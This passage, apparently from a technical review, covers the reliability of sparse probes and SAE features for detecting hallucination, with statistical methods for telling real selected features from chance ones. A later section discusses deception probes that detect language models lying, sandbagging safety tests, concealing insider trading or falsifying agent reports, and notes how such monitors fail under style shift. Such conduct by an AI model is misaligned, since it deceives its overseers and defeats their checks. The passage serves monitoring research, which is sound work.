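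Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains much of this. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good single-latent probe is weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

The version with partly movable directions is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component 0.6 times its length in any perpendicular direction. That leaves plenty of room for learning, and this version's encoder was also free to learn. The versions with a completely fixed part are the cleaner test. They did nearly as well on probing but much worse on reconstruction, explaining about 0.6 of the variance compared with 0.85.

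Massive activations, which are abnormally large values in a few residual-stream coordinates, are another possible cause. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. This is an extreme version of the spikes in Chen and Tang's model of high-dimensional data.

Such a direction distorts both SAE training and evaluation. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction. Many different sets of latents can also add up to the same large component, so each training run may use a different one. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run.

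An L1 penalty largely fixes this. Many current SAEs limit how many latents are active but not how large their activations are. Building the main direction from several badly aligned latents takes larger activations than using well-aligned ones, so penalising activation size favours well-aligned latents. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the main direction before training also helped.

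However, massive activations do not explain why SAE probes do badly. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four text-classification tasks, with and without the main direction in the SAE's training data. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Gemma 2 9B, the source of Kantamneni and colleagues' main results, was also the least affected of the ten models.

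Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on Gemma 2 2B. Probes on latents from the newer architectures performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Neurons against learned features

Most of these comparisons use dense probes on raw activations as the baseline. For someone who wants a short list of features, a sparse probe on neurons is a more relevant baseline, and it doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

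Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoder features with feed-forward neurons on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a small number of active features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. To make the neurons comparable, they kept only the most active ones at each token and set the rest to zero. They also counted each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

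In tests of eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the neurons matched or beat the transcoder on every model. One reason may be that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. In the later layers of most of the models examined, such copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activations.

The transcoders did consistently better on one group of tasks, the compound words from Gurnee and colleagues' study. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. The transcoders did better again, but the neurons still averaged an AUROC of 0.988, which would normally suggest that they represent the phrases well.

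To check, the researchers looked at the text that activated each selected feature most strongly. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder, but almost never for the neurons. The neurons separated the examples in the test but were responding to something broader or different, like the "prime factors" neuron described earlier.

The result was less extreme for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which divides its feed-forward layers into many small blocks and has far more neurons. The text with the strongest activation contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Larger sets of neurons may therefore include more that respond to specific phrases, but the learned features were still much better at this.

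A learned dictionary is thus most useful for a readable probe when the concept is narrow and has its own feature. It is less clear that a dictionary would help detect hallucination, which has no characteristic phrase and may not have its own feature.

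## Are the selected features real, or an accident of the sample?

An L1 probe trained on 50 labelled answers can be accurate even if many of its selected features would change in a new sample. Several checks can show whether the probe beats chance. Checking the selected features is harder, and only those that separate the classes strongly are likely to pass. Even a feature that is selected in every sample may be irrelevant but correlated with the relevant ones.

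### Why the list changes

Suppose the true difference in mean activation between the classes is 1.0 for one neuron and 0.9 for another, and within each class both neurons have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An L1-penalised probe first selects the neuron with the larger estimated difference and usually leaves the other out. With 25 answers per class, the gap between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.13, while the true gap is only 0.1, so the probe selects the weaker neuron first in about 21% of samples.

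Suppose a probe uses five neurons, one from each of five unrelated pairs like this. Two separate samples would produce the same five neurons only about 13% of the time. But all 32 possible lists have an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94, so accuracy gives almost no indication of which list is right. Lee and colleagues' L1 probes on real activations were also accurate, although only four of the top 20 coordinates recurred in all five folds.

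Some noise features are also selected by chance, and a new sample will probably favour different ones. Choosing the penalty for accuracy does not prevent this. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used data on vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes had no real relation to vitamin production. A lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

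### Selecting inside each fold

Cross-validation gives a reliable estimate of accuracy only if the features are chosen without using the held-out answers. A common mistake is to rank the features on all 50 answers, keep the best ten, and then cross-validate a probe on those ten. Even if all 4,096 features were independent noise, this would give a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.97, because the ten features were chosen partly for how well they separate the held-out answers.

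Nested selection avoids this. For each of five folds, the researcher sets aside ten answers and uses the other 40 to standardise the features, filter them, choose the penalty and fit the probe. She then scores the ten held-out answers. Any tuning needs its own cross-validation within the 40. With so few labels, it may be better to fix the number of features in advance and skip the tuning.

Nested selection works with 50 labels and produces five lists of selected features to compare. Those lists will be more alike than lists from separate samples would be, because any two training sets share three quarters of their answers.

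### Shuffled labels and random supports

A shuffled-label run repeats the whole procedure after assigning the labels to the answers at random. If the researcher does this B times, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled runs with at least the real AUROC) / (B + 1)

With 25 answers per class, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The real AUROC therefore has to be above roughly 0.64 to beat 95% of the shuffled runs, and cross-validation can raise that threshold slightly. The shuffled runs also show how many features the procedure selects when the labels carry no information. If it selects eight from shuffled labels too, then getting a short list from the real labels is not evidence that the selected features are real.

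An unrestricted shuffle breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including nuisance variables such as topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a stricter shuffle. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. A probe could therefore do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, separately in each fold, and reuses the penalty from the real probe. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B. For hallucination, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among answers on the same topic.

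The random-support baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the selected features with the same number of random ones. It tests whether the selection improved the detector, and it takes little compute and no extra labels. The random features should come from the same layers as the selected ones and be active about as often. Otherwise the selected features might perform better only because the random ones are rarely active.

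Beating both baselines is evidence that the procedure finds some signal, but only weak evidence that any particular feature is real, since a list with three real features and five false ones could easily beat them.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether probes find linguistic information or just memorise words. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

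| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate, but it was also much more able to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

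*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best model for the control task therefore simply memorises each word's label, so the task may be too unlike real language to be a fair comparison.

A probe can learn a control task only if something recurs between training and test. If the 50 labelled answers are all to unrelated questions, giving each question a random label is the same as shuffling the labels. A control task is useful when several answers share a topic or a template, because the researcher can then give each topic a random label and see whether the procedure learns it. If it does, a good score on the real labels could also come from recognising topics.

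### Stability selection

None of these checks limits the number of false features on the list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection does, under certain assumptions:

1. Draw half of the labelled examples at random, without replacement.
2. Fit an L1 probe to that half, lowering the penalty until q features have entered.
3. Record which features entered.
4. Repeat about 100 times.
5. Keep every feature that entered in at least a share t of the runs, where t is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

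If V is the number of irrelevant features that remain on the final list, its expected value satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)d)

The bound comes from splitting the examples into two halves and fitting a probe to each. If a feature enters in a share t of all halves, it must enter in both halves of at least a share 2t − 1 of the splits. An irrelevant feature enters in any one half with probability at most q/d, and the two halves are independent samples, so it enters in both with probability at most (q/d)². By Markov's inequality, the chance that this happens in at least a share 2t − 1 of the splits is at most (q/d)²/(2t − 1). Summing over at most d irrelevant features gives the bound.

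Limiting the probability to q/d requires two assumptions. The procedure must pick relevant features at least as well as random guessing, and the irrelevant features must be exchangeable, meaning that each is equally likely to be selected. Independent, identically distributed features satisfy the second assumption, but real activations probably don't.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) offers a variant that fits probes to both halves of every split. The bound then holds for any number of splits, even one. The paper also gives bounds that do not require exchangeability. These limit the number of features on the final list that have a low chance of entering in a single run, relevant or not. The variant is a sensible default because it takes no more fits than the original.

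### A worked example with 50 answers

Take the 50 answers and 4,096 coordinates of the running example, with q = 20 and t = 0.8. Each run uses 25 answers and stops when 20 coordinates have entered. Suppose that after 100 runs, one coordinate has entered 93 times, another 84 times, a third 61 times, and no other more than 40 times. The first two pass the threshold. The bound on the expected number of false selections is

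20² / (0.6 × 4,096) ≈ 0.16

This is an average over repeated samples of 50 answers, so it does not mean that each of the two coordinates has a 92% chance of being genuine. The bound limits an expected count and can exceed one (*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, 2014). With q = 50 and the same threshold, it would be 1.02.

The threshold that gives this low bound also misses many genuine features. The last three columns give the approximate chance that a genuine feature passes the threshold if its true mean difference is 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that the features are independent and that each run keeps the q largest estimated mean differences.

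| q | t | Bound on false selections | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 24% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 4% | 52% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 6% | 57% | 97% |

A mean difference of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 for the feature alone. So with 50 labels, stability selection reliably finds only features that are good detectors on their own. If hallucination depends on ten neurons with a difference of 1 each, the list will contain one of them on average. The procedure is still usable, but an empty list is unsurprising and does not mean that the detector fails.

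### Duplicates and impostors

Near-duplicate neurons can make stability selection miss a real signal. If each run selects one of two such neurons more or less at random, each appears in about half of the runs and neither passes a threshold of 0.8. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that one can instead count how often at least one member of a group is selected. A researcher could use unlabelled text to form groups of highly correlated neurons and report the group.

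An irrelevant feature that correlates with several relevant ones causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example where the irrepresentable condition fails, the irrelevant third neuron has the largest mean difference and enters the probe first, so the probe would select it repeatedly across resamples.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso can fix this. In each run, it multiplies each feature's penalty by a separate random factor. Suppose the factor in the three-neuron example is 1 or 2 with equal probability. With unlimited data and a weak penalty, the lasso selects the two relevant neurons in every run. It omits the third when that neuron's factor is 2 and at least one of the others has a factor of 1. It selects the third in five of the eight equally likely combinations, or 62.5% of runs, so a threshold of 0.8 removes that neuron.

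Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this method can find the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails, given enough data and a weaker condition on the correlations. In their gene data, the randomised lasso separated all six unshuffled genes from the shuffled ones, while ordinary stability selection separated four and the plain lasso three. The method is worth trying with 50 labels, but it does not remove the sampling noise shown in the table above.

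### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false features on the list. The method gives each feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label beyond what the real features provide. An L1 probe then chooses among all 2d features. Let W_j be the absolute weight of feature j minus that of its copy. For an irrelevant feature, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values is an estimate of the number of false features among the large positive ones. To keep the false discovery rate below a target r, we find the smallest cut-off c > 0 for which

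(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −c) / (number of features with W_j ≥ c) ≤ r

and keep the features with W_j ≥ c.

The original knockoff method required a linear model and at least as many examples as features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removed both requirements with model-X knockoffs, which are valid for finite samples whatever the relation between features and label, including logistic regression.

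In exchange, the researcher needs to know the joint distribution of the features. This is easier for activations than for genes, because she can collect as many activation vectors as she wants from unlabelled text. She would still need to model their distribution well, and activations are not Gaussian.

The 1 in the numerator is the harder limit. With a target of 10%, the fraction can fall to 0.1 only if at least ten features pass, so the method returns either ten or more features or none. Fifty labels will rarely support ten features, so knockoffs are a poor choice for the running example, though they could work with several hundred labels.

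### Are dense directions more stable?

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured how much dense probes change when some training data are removed. The RAPTOR probe is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty whose strength is tuned on validation data. For three models and six datasets, the researchers refitted each probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity between pairs of weight vectors.

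Averaged over layers, the median cosine between refits was 0.90 for the tuned penalty and 0.81 for a fixed one. The tuned probe was more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations. The mean-difference direction was even more stable on average, but it was the weakest detector in the paper's larger accuracy comparison. It averaged 74.7% across layers, against 78.3% for the fixed penalty and 81.9% for the tuned one. Any two refits share about four fifths of their examples, so these cosines are higher than separate samples would give.

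The paper's theory explains part of this. It assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance and labels that depend on one true direction. Let a be the length of the part of the weight vector that lies along the true direction, and r the length of the rest, which is noise. For probes trained on separate samples, the noise parts are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the two weight vectors is about

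a² / (a² + r²)

The ridge strength changes both lengths. In this model, accuracy on new examples, like stability, depends only on the ratio of a to r, so the ridge strength that makes the probe most accurate also makes it most stable.

The theory does not explain why the mean difference is more stable but less accurate. The likely reason is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the mean difference is a stable estimate of a direction that isn't the best detector. A very strong L2 penalty moves logistic regression towards the mean difference, so on real activations there can be a trade-off between stability and accuracy that the idealised model lacks.

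Dense probes can also be unstable. In the earlier example with ten genuine features among 4,096, the mean-difference probe trained on 50 answers had an AUROC of 0.65. For that probe, a² is 10 and r² is about 328, so two such probes trained on separate samples would have a cosine of only 0.03.

Cosines are also hard to compare with the overlap between sparse lists. If two probes each use a different neuron from the same correlated pair, their cosine is zero, even though their scores have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. A fairer comparison is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same new answers, which needs no labels. This correlation can be high even when the lists share no features, in which case the detector is repeatable but its explanation changes with the sample.

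### Neurons that did come back

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertLens*, report that the neurons they select are stable across models and datasets. Their method treats every neuron as a detector for a concept such as "cat". It ranks sentences by the neuron's activation and calculates average precision, the mean of the precision at each positive sentence in the ranking. Every neuron that scores above a threshold counts as an expert on the concept. The earlier version, *ExpertLens* (2025), compares each concept's expert sets at successive checkpoints in the training of Pythia models. The overlap was low before about step 36,000 of 143,000 and grew as training continued. Successive checkpoints are versions of one model, so this comparison does not show how much the sets would change with a new sample of sentences.

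The selection rule probably accounts for some of the stability. It scores each neuron separately and doesn't limit how many are selected, so near-duplicates don't compete as they do under an L1 penalty, and the rule can keep all of them.

The amount of data matters too. With 500 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, for example, a mean difference would have a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.28 in the running example. "Cat" is also an easier concept to detect than hallucination, because particular words signal it.

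Scoring neurons one by one would not produce a reliable list from 50 answers. If we kept every feature with an estimated difference above 0.5 in either direction, we would usually keep both neurons of the correlated pair, but also about 315 noise features out of 4,096. A higher cut-off would remove the noise features, but the selection would again vary from sample to sample.

Stability across models is a weaker property than stability across samples. Neurons in different models have no common numbering, so only the pattern of overlap between concepts can recur, such as "dog" sharing more expert neurons with "cat" than with "jacket". Recurrence of this pattern supports using the method to study how models organise concepts, but it doesn't show that a particular neuron belongs in a detector.

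### Dictionaries from different seeds

A list of selected SAE latents can also vary because the latents depend on how the autoencoder was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

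Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. A clear description therefore does not prove that another training run would produce the same latent.

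In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and the matching rule was looser because it used only decoder directions.

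The unstable latents were active on fewer tokens than the stable ones (0.18% against 0.44%), more often responded to word fragments, and contributed less to reconstruction. As a group, however, they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each SAE divided that subspace up differently, so a probe could find the same information in two dictionaries and still select different latents.

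How stable the latents are depends a good deal on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty and about 62 latents active at once, only 0.3% of latents were unstable and 81% were stable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the standard type. Training the standard type for longer reduced its unstable share only to about 8%. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

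Someone who always uses the same public dictionary won't notice any of this, because refitting the probe leaves the latents unchanged. Comparing two public dictionaries can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may overstate how repeatable the latents are.

### A procedure for 50 labels

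1. Before using the labels, choose the layer and the type of feature. Drop features that are active in only a few of the 50 answers, and use unlabelled text to group features with correlations above about 0.9.
2. Fix the number of features, for example at eight, and estimate AUROC with five-fold nested selection. Repeat this over ten random divisions into folds, and do the same for a dense probe with shrinkage.
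3. Run everything again on 199 sets of shuffled labels, shuffling within topics if topics recur. If the real AUROC doesn't beat at least 95% of the shuffled runs, stop.
4. Compare the selected features with 200 random sets of the same size.
5. Split the answers into two balanced halves 50 times and fit an L1 probe to each half, stopping at 20 features. Keep the features or groups that enter in at least 80% of the 100 fits, and report these shares along with the bound.
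6. For SAE latents, look for a match to each one in a dictionary trained from another seed.
7. If no feature passes step 5, present the probe as a detector only, and don't interpret its features.

The best use of 50 more labelled answers would be to test the features that passed. With only three candidates, each with a known sign, requiring an estimated difference above 0.6 keeps the chance of any false confirmation below about 5%. A feature with a true difference of 1 would pass this test 92% of the time, compared with 10% for step 5.

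## Does a short feature list show what the detector will respond to?

A short feature list gives only a rough idea of what a detector will respond to, and it is least reliable for text unlike the training data. Feature descriptions have helped researchers pick features that keep working on new text. But some descriptions were wrong, and some features that sounded irrelevant worked better on new text than the obvious ones.

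To read a sparse probe, a person describes each feature on the list and combines the descriptions into an account of the detector. The account is useful if a reader can use it to predict the detector's scores on new text. Suppose the probe in the running example kept three latents with positive weights, and a reader described them as responding to exact dates, hedging words and lists of names. She would then predict that adding "perhaps" to a correct answer will raise its score. She can test this by writing 20 pairs of answers, with and without "perhaps", and running the detector on them. This takes no new labels, because she compares her predictions with the detector's scores, not with true labels.

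A reading of the feature list can pass this test even when the detector fails. If a detector is described as responding only to English and it misses every French example, the reader understood it correctly.

### Testing descriptions of SAE latents

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether descriptions can show which latents will keep working. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly under distribution shift. For each task, they:

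1. took the eight latents with the largest mean differences between the classes
2. had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe what each latent responds to
3. had a second language model, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, telling it about the shift so that it could place spurious latents lower
4. trained probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight, and tested them on the shifted text

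If some of the eight latents reflect accidents of the training data, dropping the low-ranked ones should help. Cutting the list from eight latents to one raised AUROC by 0.024 on detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on a test of logical entailment. On the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the same cut lowered AUROC by 0.077. (The main text prints this change as an increase, but Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the task needs all eight latents, and their appendix lists it as the one where pruning failed.)

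The two gains are also small compared with what the probes had lost. On the shifted "living room" texts, which were in French, pruning raised AUROC from about 0.62 to 0.64, while the best latent had scored 0.99 in English. The table gives the AUROC of each latent alone.

| o1's rank | Description (shortened) | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | locations, especially indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
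| 3 | rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | places within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | places and attractions, often in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The descriptions were misleading at both ends of the ranking. The top latent's description implies that it responds to living rooms in any language. But when Kantamneni and colleagues tested it on translations of the phrase into 15 languages, it was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. The bottom latent, apparently about laboratory equipment, did best of all in French. The researchers did not find out why, but suggest that this latent's description may be poor or that the French test set may contain some unrelated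 clue.

The rank correlation between o1's ranking and the French AUROC is only 0.17 over all eight latents and rises to 0.75 without the laboratory latent. The descriptions are therefore somewhat informative, but in a list this short, one bad description can remove most of their benefit.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found the best single latent for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe it. Many descriptions fit the task. The best latent for recognising basketball players, for example, responds to basketball terms and has an AUROC of 0.943. Others don't fit, for several different reasons:

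- **The description is wrong.** One latent identified texts about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.
- **The latent is probably spurious.** The best latent for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responds to strings of numbers and has an AUROC of 0.782.
- **The latent tracks the length of the text.** A latent with a description about mathematical and programming notation separated short texts from long ones perfectly. It also reached about 0.99 on three sets of news articles, apparently because length gave away the label there too.

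Someone who sees only the list can't tell whether an odd description is wrong or the detector really does rely on something odd. She has to go back to the data to find out.

### Finding faults in the training data

An odd feature description can still be a useful warning about the labels. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 that responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. They then checked the last token of each text and found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. A detector that learned this difference would score well on the test set but could fail if someone trimmed the trailing spaces.

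Another latent revealed wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent responds to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output conflicted with the label turned out to be ungrammatical. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences to be mislabelled.

Both discoveries can also be made with a dense probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression for the human-or-AI task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation. On CoLA, most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that a logistic regression most confidently marked as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. So one can learn a good deal about a dense probe by running it on a lot of text and reading what scores highest, without looking at its weights.

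Many SAE latents already have descriptions on public websites, and a list of latents can reveal several separate clues, whereas a dense probe gives one overall score. The CoLA latent and the logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. A probe with a single input is less able to learn systematic mistakes in the labels.

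### Deception probes outside their training data

Deception is a harder test because it takes many forms, and a detector would have to work on forms that nobody has labelled. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train this kind of probe. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers then insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

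The probe scored above 0.96 when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests (sandbagging), neither of which was in its training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried the mean difference and SAE latents. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at telling deceptive replies from unrelated text.

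Later tests were less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B with the original prompts. Its AUROC was 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On that part, the probe tended to score honest replies higher than lies. In follow-up work, the original probes also often flagged fiction and role-play.

The activations contained the information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on each of their ten test datasets, nine reached at least 0.993. The original training examples had led the probe to a direction that didn't generalise to those datasets. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer accounted for 2.7% and the choice of facts for 2.5%. Prompts about specific kinds of deception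 did better than the general ones on every dataset, and raised the AUROC on the hardest part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best prompt for each dataset by its test score.

A readable list could help most here. A sparse probe trained on these prompts would select features that activate differently under the two instructions. If one of them responded to fictional characters, a reader could predict false alarms on short stories before anyone used the detector. With a dense probe, someone would have to test it on stories to find this out. The benefit depends on how good the feature descriptions are and on whether the signal is concentrated in few enough features to list.

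*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) casts doubt on the second condition. Its probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles not seen in training. The probes had therefore failed because their training text was too uniform, and fixing them did not require a different kind of probe.

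A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, and the paper found no direction with a statistically significant signal in any domain. Probes that used five or more directions still recovered the signal, which suggests that it is spread across many features, each too weak to stand out.

If deception is this diffuse, an L1 probe with few labels is a poor way to study it. With 50 labels, stability selection would probably select no features, even where a dense probe works. However, the result is about directions in the activations, not neurons or SAE latents, so a dictionary could still contain a latent that combines the weak features into a strong one.

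Labels on existing latents give little reason to expect that a short feature list will show what the detector will respond to. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features with labels that explicitly mentioned deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It suggests that the automatic labels may be inaccurate, or that the lying may arise from computation spread over many features. This is only indirect evidence about detectors, because a feature can detect lies without being able to prevent them.

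Even with a correct description of the features, a reader can't predict when the detector will raise an alarm without knowing how high the score must be. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the cases when the threshold is set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it is set to flag 1%.

The same study shows how a probe's name can mislead. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of the agents' actions. At most, the probe detected signs of falsification that GLM had picked up from the transcript, not Gemini's internal intention to deceive.

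### Hallucination signals in different datasets

A list of features for "hallucination" may be specific to one dataset. Lee and colleagues computed the mean-difference direction separately for three datasets. The absolute cosine between these directions averaged 0.116 over three models and three pairs of datasets. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.013, so the datasets' directions are only slightly similar, though more than chance would predict.

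A dataset's two classes lay about 1.5 standard deviations apart along its own mean-difference direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.116 to that one keeps only 12% of the difference. If the spread within each class is similar along both directions, the classes are about 0.18 standard deviations apart along the second, which gives a detector using it an estimated AUROC of about 0.55. The AUROC could instead be about 0.45, since absolute cosines don't show whether the two directions agree in sign.

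Lee and colleagues then split one dataset, TruthfulQA, into two halves with different categories of question. The cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.849. They take this as evidence that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. The experiment doesn't rule out that the directions differ because each dataset has its own quirks of format and labelling. Both halves of TruthfulQA share the same quirks, so this explanation also predicts a high cosine. Lee and colleagues accept that such quirks may play some part, but they ruled out answer length, which had an AUROC of at most 0.61 by itself.

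Under both explanations, the features with the largest mean differences in one dataset will mostly not be those with the largest in another, so a sparse probe's feature list is best described as specific to the dataset it came from. Retraining on a few examples from a new dataset may not fix the detector either. With 500 such examples, dense probes on Mistral 7B averaged 0.703, against 0.931 for probes trained on the new dataset in the usual way. Detectors may transfer better between more similar datasets. Gao and colleagues' H-neurons, for example, kept much of their accuracy on most other question sets.

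The number of features a detector needs can also change from one dataset to another. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on TriviaQA activations from Gemma 2 2B, keeping only the k directions with the most variance. They tested the networks on TriviaQA and, without retraining, on HaluEval and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things.

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
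|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | not significant |

With 64 directions, the probe keeps 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. Someone who looked only at TriviaQA might think 32 or 64 directions were nearly enough. A researcher who uses cross-validation to choose how many features a sparse probe uses could make the same mistake, since cross-validation measures only how many features the probe needs on the training dataset.

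The result does not show that every short list will transfer badly. Bhandari and colleagues kept the directions along which activations vary a lot, regardless of how they relate to the label, and tested one model with a nonlinear probe. PopQA's labels are also less reliable, because the models often asked for clarification and the automatic scoring counted these requests as wrong answers.

What the probe learns from its labels seems to matter at least as much as how many directions it has. Bhandari and colleagues compared their "True" or "False" labelling scheme with ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels. The ordinary labels gave a higher AUROC on TriviaQA for two of the three models but a lower one in five of the six tests on other datasets. The two schemes also took activations at different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. We would still expect this pattern if ordinary labels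 let a probe use clues, such as answer length, that work well only on the dataset where it learned them.

### Choosing directions by their descriptions

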